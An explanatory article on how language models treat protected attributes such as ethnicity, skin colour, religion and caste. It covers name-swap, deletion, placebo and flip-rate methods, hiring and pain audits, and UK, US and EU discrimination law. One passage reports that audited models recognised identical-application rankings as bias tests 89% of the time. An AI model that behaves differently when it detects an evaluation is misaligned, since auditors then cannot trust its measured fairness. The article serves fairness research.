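# Protected attributes in language model outputs: how models treat ethnicity, skin colour and religion

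## What are protected attributes, and how can a language model treat people differently by them?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, skin colour or religion, that the law or a stated norm forbids using as grounds for unequal treatment. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help screen job applications, label social media posts and answer personal questions. The text they work from often reveals people's protected attributes, even when nobody meant to include them. Researchers test whether this information changes the models' outputs.

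In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of short texts that differed only in a person's name. For example, a man might introduce himself by writing that he enjoys quiet moments at home and that routine suits him, with the name Todd in one copy and Darnell in the other. The model had to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no when asked whether a description, such as "self-disciplined", was more likely than not to be true of the person. Törnberg collected about four million answers across 39 descriptions between January and March 2026 and measured the gap, which is the difference in the rate of yes answers between the two versions of a text.

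For "self-disciplined", the models answered yes about six fewer times per hundred for Black names than for White names, and 18 of the 19 models showed a difference in that direction. For "hireable", they answered yes about three more times per hundred for Black names than for White names. All 19 models showed a difference in that direction, but it wasn't large enough in any single model to rule out chance.

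### The attributes, and where they come apart

Race is a broad grouping of people by ancestry and appearance, such as Black or White, and the boundaries vary from country to country. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares descent, history, language or customs. Skin colour is the shade of a person's skin. Religion covers belief, practice and belonging to a faith. Caste is inherited rank, best known from South Asia, and it can divide people who share an ethnicity, a religion and a skin colour.

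Ethnicity, skin colour, religion and nationality are different attributes, though they usually go together. Two sisters with the same parents can have quite different skin tones, and a manager who favours the lighter sister for her skin tone discriminates by colour, not by race or ethnicity. A Swedish woman who converts to Islam changes her religion but keeps her ancestry, her complexion and probably her name. A Roma citizen of France is French by nationality and Roma by ethnicity, but the passport shows only the nationality. Queen Mary University of London's guidance on British law gives the similar example of a person with Chinese national origins and a British passport. It also counts British Sikhs and British Jews as racial groups, so religion and ethnicity can overlap.

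The overlap between ethnicity and religion makes experiments harder to interpret. Törnberg's list of Arab names includes Fatima, Khadijah and Abdullah, which suggest Islam about as strongly as they suggest Arab ethnicity. If a model treats Fatima differently from Emily, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether ethnicity or religion made the difference.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publishes in its amended form, covers employment. It forbids employers with fifteen or more staff to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* also reaches services, premises and education, and has nine protected characteristics: race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy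 and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Article 21 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2016 text) has the longest list, and an open one, since it bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. The three laws place the attributes that matter here differently:

| | Title VII (US) | Equality Act 2010 (UK) | Charter, Article 21 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Named | Named | Named |
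| Skin colour | Named separately | Part of race | Named separately |
| Ethnic origin | Not named; national origin is | Part of race | Named |
| Nationality | Not named | Part of race | Separate ban, within the scope of the EU treaties |
| Religion | Named; covers practice as well as belief | Named with belief; covers having no religion | Named with belief |
| Caste | Not named | Not named; ministers must add it to race | Not named; social origin and birth are |

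Caste has an odd position in the British Act. The original explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* describe a power for ministers to add caste to the definition of race. An amendment in 2013 turned the power into a duty, yet the text in force in April 2026 still leaves caste out. Acas, in *The law on race discrimination*, describes race in British law as a combination of colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so that one person's race might be white, British and of Polish origin all at once. (Acas is the public body that advises British employers and workers.)

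Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a recruiter's model scores Darnell below Todd on identical CVs, and the recruiter invites Todd. On the plain wording of the British Act, the employer has discriminated directly. The Act requires treatment "because of a protected characteristic" but does not require the victim to have it. This matters because language models often have only a name to go on, and some men called Darnell are White. The rule also protects Todd if an employer's model marks him down for his name. Title VII goes further and forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or religion, whichever group gains.

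According to Acas, indirect discrimination happens when a rule is the same for everyone but has a worse effect on people with a protected characteristic. For example, an employer might instruct a model to reject every applicant who cannot work on Saturdays. The model would reject observant Jews more often than others, even without information about anyone's religion. In Britain, the employer must then show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. American law has a similar claim, called disparate impact, and an employer can defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity.

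The EU's AI Act classes CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the core duties on such systems, including bias checks, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated 2026), and a ban on sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics has applied since February 2025. Developers may already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias.

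### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and it uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process repeats very few times for an answer of 1 or 0 and a thousand or more times for a short story.

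The model learns its probabilities by training to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In that text, the sentences around the name Darnell differ, on average, from those around Todd. The model uses a name in its calculations as it uses any other word, so it can respond differently to the two names even though nobody wrote a rule about ethnicity.

Suppose the probability of answering 1 (yes) is 52% when the man is called Todd and 49% when he is called Darnell. Where possible, Törnberg ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer. At that setting, the three-point drop changes the answer from yes to no. If the probability had started at 90%, the same drop would have left the answer unchanged. An average gap of six per hundred could therefore arise even if most pairs get the same answer twice and only a few borderline cases change.

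After this training, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that human or automated judges prefer. This teaches the model to do what users ask, refuse some requests and avoid open prejudice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, tested models available by early 2024. It describes post-training as key to preventing overtly discriminatory output, but warns that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

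Törnberg suspects such a trace in the "hireable" result. Auditors test for name-based hiring discrimination more than for almost anything else, so developers may have worked hardest to correct it and overcorrected. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it tested all 19 models only after post-training.

How a model treats a person's details also depends on the form of its answer. In classification, the model picks from a fixed set, such as a label like "toxic", a score from 1 to 5, or one of two candidates. In generation, it writes free text or code, such as a reference letter, career advice or a program that decides who qualifies for a loan. Gaebler and colleagues asked for both a prose summary of each applicant and a numerical hiring recommendation, and based their main analysis on the number. Numbers can easily be compared by subtraction, but comparing two letters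 requires first deciding what to count in them, and if a second model does the counting, it may add its own bias.

### Explicit and implicit cues

A model can respond to an attribute only if the text contains a cue to it. The cue can be explicit, as in "a Muslim applicant", or implicit, such as a name, a dialect, a custom or membership of an organisation. Most job applications contain only implicit cues, so most realistic tests rely on them.

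An implicit cue works only if the model connects it to the group, so careful researchers check that it does. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to report the race and gender of invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (October 2026), which covers newer models, reports that accuracy depends on how representative the names are of the group. It also suggests that researchers who lack true labels can estimate accuracy by running several models on the same names and measuring how often they agree. Across eight settings, agreement between three models had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy.

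Sometimes a model does not associate names with ethnic backgrounds the way people do. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) includes a pretest in which models rated 80 names for perceived ethnic background. GEITje-7B-ultra's ratings ran opposite to people's (a correlation of −0.71) and barely differed between names, so the researchers dropped it. If they had kept it and found no ethnic gap in its judgments, that would have been very weak evidence that it treats groups equally.

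Name lists have faults too. Törnberg chose names with the help of a separate model that measures how close a name is to phrases such as "Arab person", and the Arab list included Rajesh, a common Indian name. A few misplaced names would more likely obscure a gap between groups than create one, but they are a reason not to read too much into differences in the second decimal place.

Different cues for the same group can also have opposite effects. Black names slightly raised the rate of "hireable" answers. In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote introductions with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar. AAVE lowered the "hireable" rate by about 30 per hundred. Törnberg's explanation is that auditors notice names more readily than dialect, so developers have corrected for names but not for dialect.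 However, changing the dialect alters the wording throughout the text, not just a name, so a model may be reacting to informality as well as to race. This distinction may make little practical difference to an AAVE speaker applying for a job, but in law it could decide whether a complaint is about direct or indirect discrimination.

### Three things that people call bias

In one sense of the word, a model is biased if it responds differently to people from different groups when the evidence about them is identical. A counterfactual swap tests for this by replacing a cue that signals one group with a cue that signals another and keeping everything else the same. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The eight models they tested generally rated the Black, Hispanic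 and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones.

Selection rates among the real applicants could not have shown this. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when Gaebler and colleagues counted only GPT-3.5's top score as a success, but worse when they counted the top two scores. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may also have differed in their qualifications, which a swap holds fixed.

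However, this method can miss unequal treatment based on information other than names. A system that deletes every name before it rates people will show no gap when researchers swap names, but it can still give lower ratings to graduates of historically Black colleges. The college is then a proxy, which is information that can be used to guess the attribute. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact.

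Bias can also mean different error rates between groups. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts by Black users and 5% of harmless posts by White users, it is less accurate for Black users, whatever the cause. To measure this, researchers need texts with known right answers so they can count the mistakes for each group. Many questions people ask models have no known right answer. For example, two sentences about a man's quiet evenings and routine do not settle whether he is self-disciplined. In such cases, researchers can detect unequal treatment only by changing the protected attribute in the text and comparing the model's answers.

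A system can have equal error rates across groups and still rely on a protected attribute. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined a toxicity classifier built on BERT, a language model much older and smaller than today's chatbots. Of the words that most influenced its predictions, 23% referred to protected attributes. In one of their examples, a classifier gave the sentence "I like this city! There are many black people!" a toxicity probability of 0.53, enough to count as toxic. Greco and colleagues argue that most earlier work tried to equalise performance between groups without removing this reliance on particular words.

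The third meaning is stereotyped portrayal, which occurs mainly in free text. A model may repeatedly write Fatima as a devout mother and Emily as an architect without any single story containing an error. Researchers can detect the pattern only by generating many texts from the same prompt for each group and counting the occupations, settings or adjectives. They then have to interpret the counts, because some differences may be appropriate. For example, a story about Ramadan should include Muslims.

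Another test reverses the order, giving the model a description and asking for a name. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 30 sentence templates that hint at a person's age or gender, using small models, most with between one and seven billion parameters. The answers show which names a model associates with which kinds of people. They do not show how it would judge an applicant, because a model can make these associations and still give Darnell and Todd the same score.

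## How do researchers test reliance by editing the text?

The counterfactual swap is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a field experiment in which employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, even though their résumés were otherwise identical. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment. According to Gaebler and colleagues, researchers and government agencies have run such experiments on hiring, housing and criminal charges for at least fifty years.

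Researchers can run this kind of test more easily on models than on employers. An employer who received one résumé under eight names would notice, so researchers have to spread the versions over many employers and compare averages. A model has no access to earlier requests unless the software supplies them, so researchers can run the same application under all eight names and compare the scores directly. They can also run identical text twice to see how much the answer varies without any edit.

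Much of the work goes into keeping the edited text consistent. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, titles and pronouns in teaching applications. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black one could have contradicted the new name. They removed mentions of husbands and wives for the same reason. To choose names, they trained a statistical model on 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the twenty that most strongly signalled each combination of race and gender.

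### Swap, deletion, masking and placebo

Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of *n* texts. Let yᵢ(x) be 1 if the answer to text *i* in version *x* is yes, and 0 if it is no. The yes-rate for a version is the average of these:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ(x)

For a counterfactual swap, researchers subtract the yes-rates for the two groups:

swap gap = R(Black) − R(white)

In a deletion, also called input ablation, they take the cue out and compare the original text with what remains:

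deletion effect = R(Black) − R(no description)

Masking is similar, but a neutral filler such as "[RACE]" or "Patient D" takes the place of the cue:

masking effect = R(Black) − R(filler)

Replacing text with a filler preserves the grammar and roughly the length of the sentence, but the filler looks unusual and may reveal that someone has hidden something. Deleting the text leaves a more natural but shorter sentence.

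Both methods have a common weakness, which is that adding any description at all to a text may change the answer. Researchers can check for this with a placebo attribute, an irrelevant trait such as being left-handed:

placebo comparison = R(Black) − R(left-handed)

In an invented example, a model reads short profiles and decides whom to shortlist. It shortlists 50% of the profiles when they contain no description of the applicant, 44% when they describe the applicant as "left-handed", 52% when they say "white" and 55% when they say "Black".

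| Comparison | Calculation | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, "Black" against "white" | 55 − 52 | +3 |
| Deletion, "white" | 52 − 50 | +2 |
| Deletion, "Black" | 55 − 50 | +5 |
| Placebo against no description | 44 − 50 | −6 |
| "White" against placebo | 52 − 44 | +8 |
| "Black" against placebo | 55 − 44 | +11 |

A regulator checking whether the model treats the two groups alike would use the swap, which shows a three-point advantage for Black applicants. For a Black applicant deciding whether to mention race, the deletion is the relevant test, and it shows that mentioning race raises the yes-rate by five points. The placebo comparison separates the racial meaning of the words from the effect of having any description. Both words raise the yes-rate a good deal compared with an irrelevant description, which lowers it by six points. Someone who ran only the deletion for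 "white" would find a two-point effect and might conclude that the word hardly matters.

The swap gap is the same whichever baseline the researcher uses, because 5 − 2 and 11 − 8 both equal 3. So race can affect a model's answers even when the swap gap is zero, if both words raise the yes-rate by the same amount.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on activities and interests. In some versions this section hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, and in others it was neutral. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) then chose between each résumé and a copy without the section. They chose the version with an ethnic hint in 59% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the background, and the version with a neutral section in 65%. Most of the advantage therefore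 probably came from having an extra section, although a test that only deleted the section with the ethnic hint would have suggested that the hint itself helped. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated the two résumés as tied in at least 94% of comparisons.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a placebo test with the word "standing", which is unrelated to a person's background. Across five models, adding "White" raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on a selection task by 0.025 and adding "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The race words therefore had an effect that an arbitrary word did not. One placebo word is a weak control, though, because "standing" might have had its own peculiar effect. A list of irrelevant words would give a better estimate.

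Placebos can also expose a false impression of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rank four copies of the same application under names typical of four racial groups. The models tied all four copies every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties are therefore not evidence about race specifically, and perhaps not about how the models would rank real applicants, who never submit identical applications. When asked what the request was for, the models called even the hobby version a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on groups of applications that varied in quality, where the comparison was much less obvious.

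Researchers also delete parts of a text to find out which part causes a gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes racial differences in recruitment tasks that depend on the wording of the job advertisement. Its deletion test suggests that the explicit label on the candidate causes these differences, rather than incidental wording.

### How many decisions flip

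An average gap can hide many changes in individual decisions. The flip rate is the share of texts whose decision differs between two versions:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ(Black) − yᵢ(white)|

The flip rate uses the same formula as the swap gap but takes absolute values, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. In the invented example, yes-rates of 52% and 55% are compatible with any flip rate from 3% to 93%. A model could reject one set of people when the text contains "white" and a nearly opposite set when it contains "Black", and the yes-rates would still be almost equal.

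This distinction also matters when developers try to make a model fairer. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds swapped copies of texts to the model's data. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that a naive use of this method fails to meet fairness requirements for individuals when the model is in use.

Models can change their answers even when the text stays the same. Software usually picks each token partly at random, and answers can vary even at settings that should prevent this. Researchers therefore need a noise floor, which is how often the answer changes between two runs of identical text. If editing the attribute changes answers more often than that, only the excess can count as evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

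Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured both rates. They gave four small open-weight models descriptions of patients in acute pain and asked them to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a painkiller. For one model, ministral-3, the decision on whether to give a strong opioid differed in 16% of pairs when the two runs used the same patient name but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the software's random choices). When both the name and the seed changed, the decision differed in 19% of pairs. Without the noise floor, a reader might have attributed the whole 19% to the patient's identity.

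In a second study with 24 model configurations, Young and Matthews found that the flip rate exceeded the floor by a median of half a percentage point, and by 4.2 points at most.

### Why the word "white" causes trouble

English-language writers often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is white. They write "a Black president", but just "a president" if the president is white. Linguists call the labelled group "marked" and the unlabelled group "unmarked". Phrases like "a white cartoonist" are rare in the text a language model learns from, so the model may respond to their oddness as well as their meaning.

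Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, argue that this has distorted a common kind of test. They took template sentences with a blank for the group, such as a plain description of what a cartoonist does, and filled the blank with each of six racial groups. Models then had to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, the researchers computed this gap:

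gap for a group = the group's error rate − the average error rate over all groups

One error the researchers counted was calling a positive or neutral sentence negative. In one of three sets of templates, most of the ten models they trained for this task made that error significantly more often than average when the sentence mentioned White people. All ten were also less likely to mistake neutral or negative sentences about White people for positive ones. The pattern was often similar for sentences about African Americans. The results were much the same when the researchers prompted models without training them for the task.

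Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that these results reflect prejudice against White people in the models. They suspect markedness instead, but present this as a conjecture. To confirm it, someone would have to train a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently, which would be very expensive. The models they tested have at most 13 billion parameters and are much smaller and older than today's leading chatbots. Two of the newer ones, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, had the smallest differences between groups in how often they wrongly classified a sentence as negative, so the problem may be shrinking.

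Markedness might also explain some of the three-point gap between "white" and "Black" in the invented example, because the word "white" is unusual in a job profile. Repeating the swap thousands of times would not reveal this. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding an unlabelled version, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO". This helps, but a model need not assume an unlabelled CEO is White, so the unlabelled text represents a mixture of groups.

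Names largely avoid the problem because almost every application has one. But they bring problems of their own.

### What else a name carries

Names can suggest class, age and birthplace as well as ethnicity. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that make decisions, researchers asked four models what they inferred from the names. All four identified the intended race every time. One also associated 93% of the typically Black names with lower status, while a Qwen model associated none with it. Swapping in one of these names therefore usually changed both race and class for the first model, but only race for the Qwen model. If the two models treated applicants differently, the difference might have come from their ideas about class.

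Names that are typically Hispanic also suggested foreign birth, in 70% of a Llama model's ratings and all of Qwen's. People made the same association in 95% of cases. *AgentFairBench* therefore does not treat any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race.

Names can also signal age, which is harder to notice. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) used Claude Haiku to infer voters' race from their names, and found that the voters it labelled Black were 7.4 years younger on average than their self-reported race would predict. This suggests that the names the model most readily recognises as Black are more common among younger people. A researcher who picks the most recognisable names may therefore also be picking younger-sounding applicants. Leaving out cases where a model declines to answer can also distort a comparison.

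A model's software may represent a common first name as one token but split a rare name into several, which could affect how easily the model connects the name with anything else. To separate the effect of splitting from the effect of ethnicity, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) uses 200 pairs of names. The two names in each pair come from the same racial and gender group and are matched on frequency, length and how strongly they signal that group, but one is a single token and the other is split.

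Even one unusual name can create an apparent difference between groups. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, as their reference. The model gemma3 rated the pain of all the other groups 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used Baker alone, they would have seen a small but consistent tendency to take White men's pain less seriously, even though the difference came almost entirely from that one name.

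Other cues can give different results from names, as in Törnberg's dialect experiment. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares Black and White users who reveal their race in different ways. Names produced little or no average difference between the two groups, but dialect and explicit statements of race often produced one. When users asked GPT-5.2 otherwise identical legal questions, some cues led to more favourable advice for Black users and others to less favourable advice.

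### Wording, layout and the number of tests

A gap may also depend on how the researcher phrases the request. Gaebler and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 by having another model translate their instructions into a foreign language and back, which produced four new versions. They also tried adding an instruction to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination. The moderate advantage for minority applicants persisted in every version. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no effect of wording after they corrected an error. Their reworded instructions had seemed to lower the scores of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but in this part of the study the Black names happened to be on weaker applications than the White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

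List order had a clearer effect in the same audit. Models ranked the first candidate 0.11 places higher than they otherwise would have, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. Forced choices can also mislead. When Chen and Xiao prohibited ties, comparisons with an Anglo candidate produced a selection ratio of 0.39, well below the 0.8 at which American regulators become concerned about real hiring. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) recommends presenting the options in both orders and reading the probability the model gives each one, instead of recording a single answer.

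Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5% chance of showing a difference when none exists. With 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence from each test when they run many. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after this correction.

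The result can depend on which tests researchers group together when they correct for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, and 25 passed the usual significance threshold. Six remained significant when they corrected only for the seven patient groups within each model, task and outcome, and none did when they corrected for all 1,386. All six showed higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids for Black patients than for White men. The stricter correction makes sense for a claim about models in general, but a hospital planning to use one particular model might reasonably care about the six.

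Finding no significant differences does not prove equal treatment, since a study may be too small to detect a gap. In the larger study, Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings on the clinician-written cases. Their evidence on opioids was weaker, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested how sensitive their method was by adding artificial gaps to their triage rankings. They recovered a gap of 0.48 after adding one of 0.50, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

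### Does deletion hide the attribute?

Researchers delete an attribute from the text to test whether a model relies on it. Many organisations also delete attributes to prevent discrimination, on the theory that a system cannot discriminate by information it does not have. This can fail when the rest of the text contains proxies for the attribute.

Greco and colleagues used their system NLPGuard to try the remedy on the BERT toxicity classifier they had examined. First, they estimated how much each word contributed to the classifier's predictions and listed the 400 most influential. Then GPT-3.5 marked 93 of these words, the 23% mentioned earlier, as referring to protected attributes. (Two human experts marked fewer, 72 and 66.) Finally, the researchers removed those words, or whole sentences containing them, from the training data and retrained the classifier.

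Removing whole sentences left only 37 words that referred to protected attributes in the new top 400, a reduction of about 60%. For a different kind of text, employees' reviews of their companies, the reduction was 79%. Accuracy did not fall much and by some measures rose slightly. But 21 of the 37 words were not on the original list, so the retrained classifier had partly replaced the deleted words with others of the same kind. These figures count influential words and do not measure differences in how the classifier treats people, which could persist even as the count falls.

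*Invisible Signals*, a master's thesis by Buyreu Real (2025), removed words by type from 921 real résumés, donated by people in Europe who also answered questions about themselves. He sorted the words into groups such as places, occupations, skills and proper names, and trained a small classifier to guess each person's attributes. He ran twelve experiments for each attribute: one with all the words, one without any of the groups, five that kept a single group and five that removed a single group. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which would be around 0.5 for random guesses between two equally common categories.

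| Words left in the résumé | Foreign or local | Religious or secular | Woman or man |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Places only | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| All except places | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Occupations only | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| All except occupations | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| No groups | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Most of the information about foreignness came from place names such as Colombia, Buenos Aires and Lima. Information about gender was spread more widely through the text, and the classifier could still guess gender fairly well without any words about occupations. Buyreu Real concluded that the classifier could not reliably infer religion.

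The "foreign" label records whether people see themselves as foreign where they live, which is not the same as ethnicity. The religion test put Christians, Muslims, Hindus and others in a single category, so it shows little about whether a model could recognise a Muslim applicant. The most serious problem is that the classifier scored 0.56 on foreignness when the cleaning should have left it nothing to read. It gave different answers for different people, so some text must have remained. Each score is also the best of at least ten attempts, so all of them are inflated. Reading the whole résumé may improve the score by closer to seven points (from 0.56 to 0.63) than thirteen (from 0.50 to 0.63).

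Larger models can infer much more from a résumé. Chen and Xiao's Sydney résumés had no names and all listed English as the only language, so the only clues to an applicant's background were in the activities and interests section. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Gaebler and colleagues could also predict race quite accurately from applications without names, pronouns or colleges, and removing those details barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups.

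A model that can infer someone's background may not use it. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores from 0 to 100, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, however, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymous résumés from Singapore with different languages, hobbies and volunteer work, and found that models favoured the ones that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men. Languages might explain some of the disagreement, since only Tan and colleagues varied them and a language can be a real qualification for a job. Other researchers have added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, as in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), or edited the model's activations instead of the text.

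If an edit leaves the name in the text, a model can still infer ethnicity with few other clues. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race. The best result from names and locations was 84.7% accuracy. The standard method, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's area, reached 68.2%. The samples had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, which put the standard method at a disadvantage because it works best on White voters. In Florida, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 49% for the standard method.

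Dasanaike also deleted parts of each record. Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell from 83.8% to 82.8% without the location and to 76.0% without the first name. With only a surname, it was still right 69.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses, so an employer who hides only first names doesn't conceal much.

The standard method tends to mistake Black voters in richer neighbourhoods for White ones. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports that using Gemini about halved the link between income and errors in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, although for Hispanic voters the link was sometimes stronger than with the standard method.

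Names can reveal religion and caste too, but much less evenly. In Lebanon, where voter records list religious sect, Gemini picked the correct sect out of seven 64% of the time. It recognised 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where some surnames are closely tied to caste, it identified 97% of people from Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically excluded Dalit communities, compared with 48% among village leaders in Rajasthan. Deleting names could therefore protect one community from recognition while making little difference to another, even within the same country.

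Police reports are a harder test because they are long and full of incidental detail. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tests bc2, a system the researchers built to make these deletions with GPT-4.1, on reports from across the United States. California prosecutors used bc2 on more than 119,000 cases in 2025. An early version missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. After the researchers fixed such errors, 3.3% of reports still contained something the law requires prosecutors to hide.

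Walia and colleagues then tested how well someone could guess the arrested person's race from what remained. They measured the chance that a statistical model would rank a report about a non-White person above one about a White person from the same county, where 0.5 is pure luck. The score was 0.821 for the full reports and 0.702 without the information covered by the law. The bc2 system also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour, which lowered the score to 0.627. A prediction from only basic facts, such as the alleged offence and the county's population, scored 0.529. If this is the lowest achievable score, removing only what the law covers leaves the score 0.173 higher than necessary, and bc2's additional deletions remove about 43% of that excess.

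These figures assume that every deletion succeeds. The researchers had another model, Grok 4.3, score each type of clue in the original reports, then left out the scores for the types that bc2 or the law would remove. An experienced prosecutor might not notice the same clues as Grok. bc2 also leaves some clues in the text on purpose. For example, if a victim speaks in African American Vernacular English, it doesn't change the quotation, because a prosecutor may need the exact words to decide on the charge.

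## What happens when models label or rate text?

A name or dialect left in a text matters only if it changes a model's decision. Törnberg ran the broadest test of this for annotation, the task of giving a text a label or score. Social scientists use models to annotate thousands of posts by tone or political opinion, and companies use them to moderate content and screen job applications.

### How names change the answers

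Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions, each with a name and two bland sentences on topics such as quiet evenings and routine. The sentences avoid words related to the 39 descriptions, so they contain almost no evidence about whether the writer is, for example, intelligent or lazy. This makes the test sensitive to the name's effect. A name might have less effect in a real post or CV, which contains much more information about its author.

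The names came from five groups, with 20 male and 20 female names in each. Every pair put a White name and a Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic name of the same gender into the same text. Sixteen of the models judged 3,000 pairs for each description, or about 750 per minority group if the four groups had equal shares. The other three models judged 1,500 pairs for each description.

The table gives some of the gaps, averaged over all 19 models. It also shows how many models had a gap in the same direction as the average, and how many had a gap that was statistically significant on its own.

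| Names, compared with White names | Description | Average gap, in percentage points | Models in that direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Black | Warm | −2.3 | 18 | 0 |
| Black | Gossipy | +1.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian | Sociable | −4.0 | 18 | 1 |
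| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Asian | Leader | −3.2 | 17 | 2 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 | 12 |
| Arab | Intelligent | +3.8 | 17 | 2 |
| Arab | Good communicator | −2.4 | 17 | 2 |
| Arab | Angry | −2.4 | 18 | 3 |
| Hispanic | Intelligent | +3.6 | 17 | 1 |
| Hispanic | Good communicator | −2.8 | 17 | 1 |
| Hispanic | Background in science or technology | −2.7 | 18 | 2 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 | 1 |

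Törnberg sees a different stereotype in each group's results. The results for the Asian group resemble the "bamboo ceiling", a pattern in which people credit Asian colleagues with intelligence but not leadership. Hispanic names made models more likely to infer poverty, and Black names made them more likely to infer aggression.

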